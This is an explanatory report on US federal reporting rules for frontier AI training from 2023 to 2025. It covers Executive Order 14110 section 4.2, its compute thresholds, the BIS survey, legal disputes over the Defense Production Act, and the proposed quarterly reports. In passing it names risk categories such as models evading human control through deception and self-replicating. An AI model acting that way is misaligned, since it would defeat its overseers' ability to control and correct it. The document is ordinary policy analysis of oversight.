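# US reporting rules for frontier AI training by developers and cloud providers, 2023 to 2025

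## What Executive Order 14110 asked developers and computer owners to report

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to US federal agencies on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information on very large AI training projects from both the companies that build the models and the companies that own or rent out the computers. This amounts to dual reporting, though the phrase does not appear in the order. Commerce ran one mandatory survey and published two draft regulations, neither of which was final when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

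Before the order, the government relied on companies' promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to the White House that they would develop AI safely and openly. *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, published by Roll Call, described the order as turning those voluntary commitments into requirements. That description fits the safety tests but not the reports required from computer owners, which drew partly on an older policy against foreign hackers.

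### How developers train a frontier model, and on whose machines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. To train it, the developer runs data through the model, measures how far the output misses, adjusts the weights a little and repeats. These steps consist of additions and multiplications, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of these computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau that handled the reporting, later defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024). This definition includes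 later fine-tuning as well as the first long run.

One modern AI chip would need several thousand years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the figure that most of section 4.2 depends on. Developers instead use a computing cluster, many machines joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one run together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, if the chips reached 34 percent of their theoretical speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reported that the largest known cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion worth of hardware and a theoretical maximum of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At Colossus's theoretical speed per chip and the same 34 percent, 60,000 chips would finish in under two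 months, so the 90-day estimate is somewhat high but of the right scale.

The high price of this hardware gives developers a reason to rent it. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, while Meta ran its clusters mainly for its own use. Renting computing hardware in this way is known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Order 14110 took its definition of IaaS from the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021). Under that definition, the provider supplies processing, storage or networks, and the customer runs software of its own choosing on them. The customer controls the operating system and the applications but usually not the underlying hardware. A person who types questions into a chatbot is not an IaaS customer, because they are using finished software.

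A developer knows what model it is training, on which data, and how the model performed in tests. A cloud provider knows who pays for a cluster, how many chips the customer holds and for how long, and can use this to calculate the most computation the customer could have used. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also distinguish a training run from the everyday use of a finished model, using technical data they largely hold already. Providers could not see which dataset the customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

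They argue that the government should also ask the operator, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results and a government that hears only from developers has to take their word. The argument rests on those incentives and not on a known case of false reporting. It is much weaker when a developer owns its cluster, because the developer and the operator are then the same company.

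### Section 4.2, clause by clause

The Federal Register published the official text as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Subsection (a) covers developers and cluster owners, (b) covers thresholds, and (c) to (e) cover foreign customers of US cloud companies.

Under 4.2(a)(i), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring developer reports: information that a company training an AI model gives the government about that model. The duty was to reach any company developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. By this term the order meant a model with all of the following features:

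- it has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if safeguards blocked users from its dangerous abilities.

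These companies were to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis." The first was any current or planned training activity, including the physical and digital protections against tampering by sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and any steps the company had taken to meet its safety objectives.

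The red-team reporting requirement depended on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, had 270 days to write. Until the guidance existed, companies were to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The clause did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons would have had nothing to report on that subject.

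The list also does not include the cluster on which a model trains or the name of the company renting out that cluster. Commerce could perhaps have asked for this information under the heading of training activities, but the president did not direct it to do so.

Under subsection 4.2(a)(ii), any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster was to report it to Commerce, along with its location and total computing power. A cloud company with a large enough cluster would not have had to say who rented it. A developer with its own cluster would have had to file a cluster report in addition to its developer report.

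Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Provisional thresholds applied until then. A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single datacenter, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. An operation count is more practical to apply than the definition of a dual-use foundation model because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do.

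These thresholds appear to have exceeded what the industry had reached when the order was issued. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading cluster doubled every nine months. Extending that trend back from Colossus puts the leading cluster of October 2023 at roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about half the threshold. In September 2024, BIS still judged that all or virtually all models in use fell below the 10²⁶ threshold.

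A developer could also pass 10²⁶ operations on a cluster too small to report. The 60,000 chips in the estimate by Heim and colleagues have a combined theoretical maximum of about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below the cluster threshold. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would miss some machines capable of frontier training, but thought it would still help identify the main owners. The threshold also applied only to machines in a single datacenter, so a developer could stay below it by spreading one run over several sites. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread runs this way more often as single sites run short of electric power.

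Subsection 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose regulations within the same 90 days for US IaaS providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Providers would have to report whenever a foreign person dealt with them to train a large AI model that could be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity", meaning a model that could help with hacking. Each provider report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and Commerce could require more information.

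A report could be required even if the customer had no bad intentions. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ threshold. Because both conditions had to be met, a foreign customer's run on the 60,000 chips would have triggered no provider report.

A "foreign person" meant anyone who was not a US person. Order 13984 defined a US person as any citizen, permanent resident, person located in the United States, or entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches. A subsidiary that a foreign company incorporated in Delaware would therefore count as a US person. So would OpenAI, which means this clause would not have required Microsoft to report a run that OpenAI carried out on Microsoft's machines. Since most of the leading Western developers are American companies, the clause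 covered almost none of the runs that developer reports mainly concerned.

Some capacity reaches its user through a foreign reseller, a foreign person that holds an account with a US provider and sells the capacity on to others. Under 4.2(c) the US provider was to forbid a reseller to offer its service unless the reseller reported each such training run, and the provider would then pass the report to Commerce. Subsection 4.2(d) dealt with identity. Within 180 days Commerce was to propose regulations making US providers ensure that their foreign resellers verified every foreign person who opened or kept an account. The resellers' records would include:

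- name and address;
- means and source of payment;
- e-mail address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times.

This duty had no computing threshold, so it would have applied even to a foreign customer renting one small server. It extended Order 13984, which in January 2021 had directed Commerce to propose identity checks for the providers' own foreign customers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives a cybersecurity rationale for the checks. Foreign attackers rent American servers, move quickly to new ones after an attack, and can hide behind resellers who may not track who their customers are. The department added a newer concern, that such actors could rent enough computing power to train AI models that assist or automate their attacks.

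### The two laws behind the clauses

The order used the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 to require reports from developers and owners of computing clusters. The act gives the president broad powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. A person who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

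Biden based the cloud clauses on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. During a declared national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, the act lets the president regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and require any person to keep records of those transactions and report on them (U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*). In his letter to Congress on the day he signed the order, Biden tied subsections 4.2(c) and (d) to the emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He also cited 4.2(e), which gave Commerce the IEEPA powers for this purpose.

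The choice of law largely explains why cloud providers did not have to report on domestic customers. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, so a provider report based on it covers only foreign customers. The DPA has no such limit, but Biden used it to ask cluster owners about their machines, not about the customers using them.

### Orders, surveys and rules

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct an agency to use powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot by itself create new power over private companies. Accordingly, under section 4.2(a) the Secretary "shall require" reports, while under (c) and (d) the Secretary had only to "propose regulations".

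An agency can require information through a mandatory survey or a regulation. In a mandatory survey, it sends questions to companies it has selected, and the DPA requires them to answer. Their duty ends once they answer, unless the agency asks again. A regulation, or rule, sets a standing duty for everyone who fits its description, and takes longer to make. The agency first publishes a proposed rule, a draft on which anyone may comment by a set date. After considering the comments, it may issue a final rule, with or without changes, or let the draft lapse. Companies have to comply only once a final rule takes effect.

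The survey was the only one of these instruments that ever bound a company under section 4.2. Executive Order 14148, one of Trump's first acts on returning to office, ended Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with section 4.2 | Ordered |
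| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models | In force for the companies surveyed |
| 29 January 2024 | Commerce publishes a rule on identity checks and provider reports; comments close 29 April | Proposed, never final |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes a rule on quarterly developer and cluster reports; comments close 11 October | Proposed, not final at the revocation |
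| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 | Revocation in force |

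## The mandatory survey of 2024 and the dispute over its legal basis

The government compelled information under section 4.2 only once, through a questionnaire. BIS sent it on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In a later Federal Register notice, BIS called the questionnaire a mandatory survey and wrote that it had collected information responsive to section 4.2(a), which covers both models and computing clusters.

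BIS chose the survey's recipients because of the models they were building or planned to build. A company that owned a very large cluster and only rented it out would not have qualified, although the order told Commerce to require a report from it too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also train models, so BIS may well have surveyed them, but it would have done so because they were developers. By BIS's own description, then, the survey did not involve dual reporting, since anything Commerce learned from it about clusters came from companies that trained models or planned to.

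### What the companies reported

The public account of the answers is a single sentence in an October 2024 press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). In it, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that developers had reported how their models performed in red-team tests, what large training runs they were planning, and what clusters they had that were big enough for such runs. This covers most of what section 4.2(a) demanded. Commerce did not mention who held the model weights or how companies protected them, which the order also covered, but the sentence is too brief to show whether BIS had left that question out.

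It is also unclear which models the test results concerned. Hardly any models in use had passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the results probably came from smaller models or from models still in development. BIS's survey rules would have allowed either, because they bind every company that receives a survey, whatever the size of its models.

In a September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called the survey a "pilot". Recipients still had to answer under the same law as for any other BIS survey, but the word suggests that BIS had come to see the survey as a trial for the quarterly reports it was then proposing. Under that proposal, a company that had already given complete answers would have had to report only later changes, so BIS evidently meant to keep the answers as a baseline.

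BIS also estimated in September that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. That range is sometimes the only figure available for the size of the group, but it is not a count of the survey's recipients, because a company could receive the survey for planning a large model before it had exceeded any threshold.

### The duty to answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts industry surveys under a standing regulation, part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A recipient must answer completely and on time, and may not give a total where BIS asked for specifics. Extensions generally last two weeks at most. BIS can excuse a company that has been in business for less than a year, has no physical presence in the United States, or has no connection to the survey's subject. If a company does not comply, BIS can issue a subpoena, and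 the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

The duty to respond under the DPA overrides private contracts, so a nondisclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering. If BIS had asked a developer about a cluster it rented, the developer could not have refused to answer by citing a confidentiality clause in its contract with the cloud provider, and a surveyed provider could not have used such a clause to avoid naming a customer.

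BIS can survey an industry's suppliers as well as its producers. Part 702 describes the letter that accompanies a survey as going to suppliers or customers of the products and services an industry uses, and its guidance gives the example of a company listing the customers who order a particular product. BIS could have surveyed cloud providers about the developers who rented their largest clusters, including American developers, without making a new rule, though it would have faced the same dispute over the reach of the DPA. Nothing in BIS's statements about the January survey suggests that it tried.

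### Confidentiality, and what remains unknown

Section 705(d) of the DPA, as printed in the U.S. Code, forbids disclosure of information obtained under the section if the president deems it confidential or the company supplying it asks for confidential treatment. The president can lift the ban only by determining that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. Under BIS's own regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, BIS deems every survey response confidential, so the company need not ask. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, decides whether to release anything.

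These provisions protect what companies submitted. They do not obviously protect facts about the survey itself, such as how many companies BIS wrote to, and Commerce felt free to describe the kinds of answers it had received. Even so, the statements of September and October 2024 leave out:

- how many companies received the survey, and which ones;
- how many answered, and whether their answers were complete;
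- the wording of the questions;
- whether officials based any decision on the answers, or used them to write a study of the industry.

It is also unclear what happened to the survey responses after Trump revoked the order. Neither section 705 nor part 702 sets a deadline for BIS to return or destroy them, so BIS may still hold them.

The law is also vague about who inside the government may read the survey responses. Until 1992, a paragraph in section 705 barred sharing information from the price-control office of the early 1950s with other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Department of Justice. Congress deleted that paragraph, and the general rule that remains mentions neither other agencies nor Congress. BIS normally carries out its surveys at the request of bodies such as the Department of Defense, so some sharing is presumably routine. It is not on record whether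 BIS gave the AI companies' test results to the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that was then beginning its own tests of new models.

A legal ban on disclosure also does not prevent theft. On 21 March 2024 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability held a hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Its chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's e-mail account the year before. She also cited a warning by John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, that the reports would give a hostile state a list of targets. When BIS proposed the quarterly reports, eight months after sending out the survey, it described the information as extremely sensitive and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

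On 14 November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for Commerce's records of the statutory authority behind section 4.2, along with senior officials' e-mails that mentioned AI and the DPA. Commerce extended its deadline by ten working days, to 28 December, and declined to search the files of unnamed staff in charge of carrying out section 4.2. It had produced nothing by that date, and the foundation sued on 10 January 2024. The suit asked a court to order the release of records, but did not ask it to decide whether the reporting duty was lawful. It was also very unlikely to reveal the companies' answers, because the Act lets agencies withhold what another statute forbids them to disclose.

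### The government's case under the Defense Production Act

BIS explained its reading of the DPA in September 2024, when it proposed the quarterly reports. The survey rested on the same power, so the explanation serves for both. It depends on four claims:

1. Section 705 lets the government compel information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.
2. Advanced AI models matter to that industry.
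3. Safety tests and training plans are relevant to such a study.
4. A duty to report with no end date can still be part of a study.

The administration's emphasis seems to have shifted during the year. On the day the survey went out, Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) summarized its position: the national security threat from AI justified using the DPA. By September, BIS was writing mainly about what defense manufacturers would need from AI. The later argument fits the statute better, because section 705 mentions the capabilities of industry but not dangerous technologies.

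Many of the critics had already objected by then. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Raimondo that the order lacked legal authority. At the March hearing, three of the four witnesses agreed with them: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, all from organizations that favor light regulation of technology. The fourth, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended the order. The most detailed legal criticism came in January 2025 in Ashley Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

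### The power to study an industry

The text of the DPA helps the government most on this point. Section 705 allows the president to obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this authority includes obtaining information for industry studies. President Obama delegated the authority to Commerce in 2012, and Commerce passed it on to BIS. BIS had long conducted surveys for such studies, and Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the AI reports as building on that history.

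Section 705 does not require an emergency, and the DPA's statement of policy, which Mehra quotes, refers to meeting defense needs in peacetime as well as in national emergencies. Several critics nevertheless objected that there was no emergency. Republican senator Mike Rounds told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. Mace added that the country was not at war, and that if AI was an emergency it was not a temporary one. The objection would be stronger against the order's cloud clauses, which are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because that act requires a declared emergency.

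The attorneys general argued more persuasively that Congress passed the DPA to encourage and prioritize production, while the order was meant to regulate the development of a technology. Thierer made the same complaint at the hearing. Most of the act does concern production. Its first title lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, and its third lets the government subsidize or lend to manufacturers. On this view, the power to collect information exists to support those other powers, and Commerce cannot use it for a separate purpose.

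Mehra takes a middle position. In the brief, Mehra accepts that the broad wording of section 705 would give the president significant discretion to demand reports from AI developers, but insists that this discretion extends only to administering the act. How strict that limit is depends on how the 2003 sentence is read. If studies of industry are a purpose in themselves, BIS needed only to be conducting a real study. If they must serve the production powers, BIS also needed to show how the answers could lead to a use of those powers. BIS did not rely on the first, more generous reading. It wrote that the information would let the government decide whether to stimulate the development of models, support particular types of model, or invest in the defense industry.

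Some objections at the hearing were to duties that the order did not contain. Huddleston testified that developers of high-risk products would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, and later spoke of innovators having to seek the government's permission. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report, but it did not require government approval to train or release a model, whatever a company's survey answers were. That weakens the comparison with a licensing system, though it does not settle whether Commerce had the authority to demand the reports.

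### AI models and the defense industry

As evidence that AI matters to defense, BIS cited products already on sale or in testing. Manufacturers were using AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more maneuverable and accurate, and to help signals-intelligence equipment pick out signals from noise. Cybersecurity firms were using it to detect attacks faster. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could extend these abilities, and that American manufacturers would have to adopt them to remain competitive because other countries were doing the same. The DPA links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support national defense.

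The examples show that AI in general is useful to the military, but they are weaker evidence about the very large models that the order covered. BIS took them from the web pages of companies such as Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and Nvidia, which have an interest in making AI sound important, and the examples describe specialized military or security systems. BIS could only write that dual-use foundation models "could" improve such products. It was asking about an industry's future importance to defense when few if any models had passed the threshold.

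Chilson objected that nothing threatened the supply of AI. He said the United States led the world in AI and the White House seemed, if anything, worried about having too much of it. He added that section 4.2 would not increase production and would only give the government sensitive commercial information. Mehra likewise argues that AI was not in short supply, citing more than $214 billion in market revenue in the year after Biden signed the order. According to Mehra, earlier presidents used the DPA for tangible shortages, such as those of ventilators and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

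A shortage would matter a great deal if Biden had ordered companies to make AI models for the military, but it matters less for a survey, since one reason to survey an industry is to find out whether there is a shortage. The 2003 sentence refers to "assessing the capabilities" of industry, and an assessment can show that they are ample. Surveys also don't increase production by themselves, so Chilson's test, if it applied to section 705, would rule out most ordinary industry surveys of employment, finances and suppliers.

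### Safety tests and training plans

The government had a simple reason for wanting companies' plans. It could not judge the future supply of advanced models without knowing how many companies intended to train them and had the hardware to do so. BIS normally asks about research and development in its surveys, but not about whether a product could help someone make a biological weapon. It gave three reasons for wanting test results and security details.

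BIS argued that a model that behaves unpredictably could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, so the government needed to know how developers had trained and tested their models before deciding where the defense industry could use them. It also argued that an enemy might disable or manipulate a model, so the government needed to know how well the developer had protected it before relying on it. Finally, BIS said that if foreign states or terrorists could use these models to develop weapons, the defense industry would have to prepare countermeasures, and test results would show what to prepare for.

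The reliability argument is the most persuasive of these, because a buyer of military equipment needs to know whether it works. Misuse is harder to connect to section 705. If a test shows that a model helps amateurs with pathogens, the government learns about a danger to the public, but only indirectly about what American industry can supply. BIS made the connection by suggesting that the results might reveal a need for investment in the defense industry. A court would have had to decide whether that was the real purpose or a way to fit a safety rule into a law about production.

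Mehra thinks the reporting requirement was a safety rule. The brief argues that the disclosures look designed to inform future regulation, and that the order justified them by vague social harms such as discrimination, bias and disinformation. This is only partly fair, because those phrases come from the order's general statements of purpose and principle, which cover the whole document. The four interim test subjects in section 4.2(a), from biological weapons to self-replication, were narrower.

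The critics had some grounds for expecting the demands to widen. BIS's proposal defined red-teaming to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and allowed questions about any other information on a model's safety and reliability. At the hearing, Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, even those on politics or religion. The three critics of the order opposed or worried about the idea, while Turner Lee supported it, especially where the stakes were high. The interim list did not require such results, but BIS's proposal did not clearly rule them out.

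The reports also had support outside the government. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, commented on the quarterly reporting proposal in *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements*. It called the reports a good first step toward obtaining information vital to national defense, but thought that a snapshot of each company's activities would be of limited use without more context.

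### A study without an end date

The order required Commerce to obtain information "on an ongoing basis", and BIS defended this by arguing that AI changes so quickly that a single survey would soon be out of date. Section 705 authorizes the president to "require such reports" as may be necessary, by regulation or otherwise, and does not limit him to one round of questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s own rules are harder to reconcile with a permanent duty to report. They define a survey as a request for information that supports both the assessment of an industry and "the development of a corresponding study". When BIS first issued these rules in 2015, it also said it might send out surveys to produce its studies. Both passages suggest a project with a subject and a finished product. Section 705 also requires the president to ensure, before the power is used, that officials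 have defined the inquiry's scope and purpose and that adequate data are not already available from another source. The scope of an inquiry that never ends is harder to define, although BIS could have reviewed the scope each time it sent new questions.

In its comment on the quarterly proposal, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) objected to "ongoing and indefinite" reporting and asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Mace had complained in March that the new powers had no logical end point. Chilson told her that the order offered no principle to limit the use of the DPA, and Thierer agreed that a future government could use the same reasoning to demand plans and data from firms in any emerging technology. The text supports their prediction, because if a technology's importance to defense is enough to justify a survey, the government could justify surveys of biotechnology, robotics or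 quantum computing on similar grounds. A defender of the order could reply that Congress chose broad language in 2003, and that an industry study that excluded new technologies would be of little use to the military.

This objection applies much less to the January survey than to the quarterly reports. The survey was a single set of questions sent to selected companies, in the form that BIS's rules describe. A judge could have upheld the survey and still found that a standing duty to report exceeded the government's legal authority.

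### No ruling from a court

No court appears to have ruled on whether the DPA authorized section 4.2(a). In January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order, Mehra still wrote of judicial review as yet to come.

According to the brief, a court would probably have been skeptical. It cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, as proof that judges do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a statute as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress did so clearly. Mehra acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and that no figures existed on the order's cost to companies. BIS estimated that the paperwork for its later quarterly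 reports would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. That is a small burden for companies that could afford such models, so a challenger would have had to rely more on the political importance of AI than on the cost of answering.

Mehra thinks a court should apply the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision on an order by President Clinton. The test requires a clear connection between the president's order and the purposes of the statute he relies on. Mehra would also want to see specific threats and tangible defense needs. BIS's September 2024 explanation met part of this standard. It tied the questions to military equipment, cyberattacks on models and foreign adversaries, but described only possible threats, not an actual one.

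Mehra does not oppose all compelled disclosure by AI companies. Mehra suggests in the brief that courts would probably defer to a new order from Trump requiring the companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if its aim was to guard against foreign adversaries. The disagreement with BIS is therefore partly about why BIS asked and how broad its questions were. Chilson went further, denying that the DPA could authorize any of section 4.2's obligations on private companies.

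He and Huddleston also argued that Biden had bypassed Congress, which was considering AI bills. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, answered that Congress had passed only 31 laws in the current session, half of them to name post offices, and that the president had to act when Congress would not. Turner Lee made a similar point about the use of the DPA. This argument may be a good political defense of the survey, but it does little to defend it legally. If section 705 already covered the survey, Biden did not need a new law. Otherwise, Congress's failure to pass one could not extend section 705 to cover it.

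The government has since moved toward voluntary arrangements, which do not test its authority under section 705. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) alleged in a complaint that September, in another suit for records, that the government had not specified a statutory basis for the framework.

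## The proposed quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to follow its one-off survey with a permanent reporting requirement. The draft would have added section 702.7 to BIS's rules for industry surveys. As the law firm Winston & Strawn pointed out, those rules required a company to respond only after BIS sent it a survey. The draft would have required companies to report every quarter without first receiving one. BIS never finalized the draft, so no company ever filed a report under it.

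The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person". The definition in the Federal Register matches Order 13984's definition of a US person, so it includes individuals as well as organizations. Businesses, universities and research centers could all qualify. A company organized abroad would not have qualified, even if it trained its model on rented American machines.

A covered person would have had to notify BIS of doing either of two things, or of planning to do so within six months:

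- conducting any AI training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The draft of the proposed rule does not mention cloud providers, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described it as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers. A cloud company would have reported large clusters because it owned them, but the draft did not require it to name the customers who used them.

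The notice would have been a short e-mail identifying the activity. The company would then have provided most of the information by answering questions from BIS. These questions had to cover the order's three subjects (training activities, model weights and red-team results) and any other information on a model's safety or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS listed all of this as information the order demanded, but the last item does not appear in section 4.2(a) of the order. BIS could also ask about other topics. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, welcomed this flexibility. He argued that regular reports would give BIS the experience it needed to judge what to ask and what the answers meant. According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted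 BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

The binding text left out some of the information BIS said it wanted. The order had demanded each cluster's location and total computing power, but the draft regulation required neither, so BIS would have had to ask for them in its questions. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, proposed adding a topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, identified a similar gap in the red-team clause. BIS's explanation named the order's four interim test subjects, from biological weapons to self-replication, but the regulation referred only to "relevant" tests. METR wanted all four written into the regulation. It also objected to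 a phrase about measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests, because a higher score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may mean the model is more dangerous.

### One training run through the calendar

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and a company was planning a 29-day run above the threshold for that September. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each would have had to include plans for the following six months. The company's deadlines in this example follow the draft, but the dates on which BIS acts are invented because the draft set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

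| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | The run is not yet reportable, because this notice covers plans only up to 15 July |
| 15 April | The company gives its first notice of the run; this notice covers plans up to 15 October |
| 22 April | BIS sends its questions |
| 22 May | Answers are due, after 30 days |
| 2 June | BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete |
| 16 June | Revised answers are due, after 14 days |
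| 20 June | BIS asks the company to clarify a point |
| 27 June | The clarification is due, after 7 days |
| 15 July | The company lists the planned run again |
| 1 to 29 September | The company carries out the run |
| 15 October | The company reports the run as an activity of the past quarter |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | With nothing further to report, the company sends seven quarterly notices of no activity, then stops |

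BIS could have returned incomplete answers as often as necessary, allowing 14 days for each revision. The draft mentions extensions only for the seven-day deadline. A new run above the threshold would have restarted the count of seven notices, so a company that trained a very large model every year would never have stopped reporting.

In this example, BIS learns of the run four and a half months before it starts. But in May the company can describe only its plans and its security, because the model does not exist yet. The company would send test results with its answers after the October notice, around 21 November if BIS again took a week to send its questions. The company could have released the model by then, since the draft did not require it to wait.

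A company that decided late to start a training run would have given no advance warning. If it decided on 20 April to start a 29-day run on 1 May, it would not have had to report the run until 15 July, almost seven weeks after the run ended. MIRI wanted companies to report such unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week, partly to remove any incentive to start a risky run just after filing a report.

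Other supporters of the rule worried more about unexpected abilities in a model than about unexpected training runs. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a one-week deadline for reporting dangerous abilities that the developer had not expected. Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed five days for major improvements with imminent implications for national defense. The youth organization Encode Justice, in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. It calculated that BIS might not have heard of such a case for two and a half months. The gap could have been slightly longer, since an event on the day after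 one notice would not have been reported until the next, three months later.

BIS could already survey a company at any time under its existing rules, so it hardly needed a new power to ask questions between quarters. Knowing when to ask was harder, which is a good reason to require prompt notice of unplanned runs. Those runs are easy to define, but "major" improvements and "unexpected" abilities are much vaguer, and a company could honestly disagree with BIS about whether it had seen one.

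Industry groups wanted fewer reports. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed semi-annual or annual reports and 60 days to answer questions. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also favored semi-annual or annual reports, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only annual reports. According to Bullock, the AI developer Anthropic asked for semi-annual reports and more time to answer questions.

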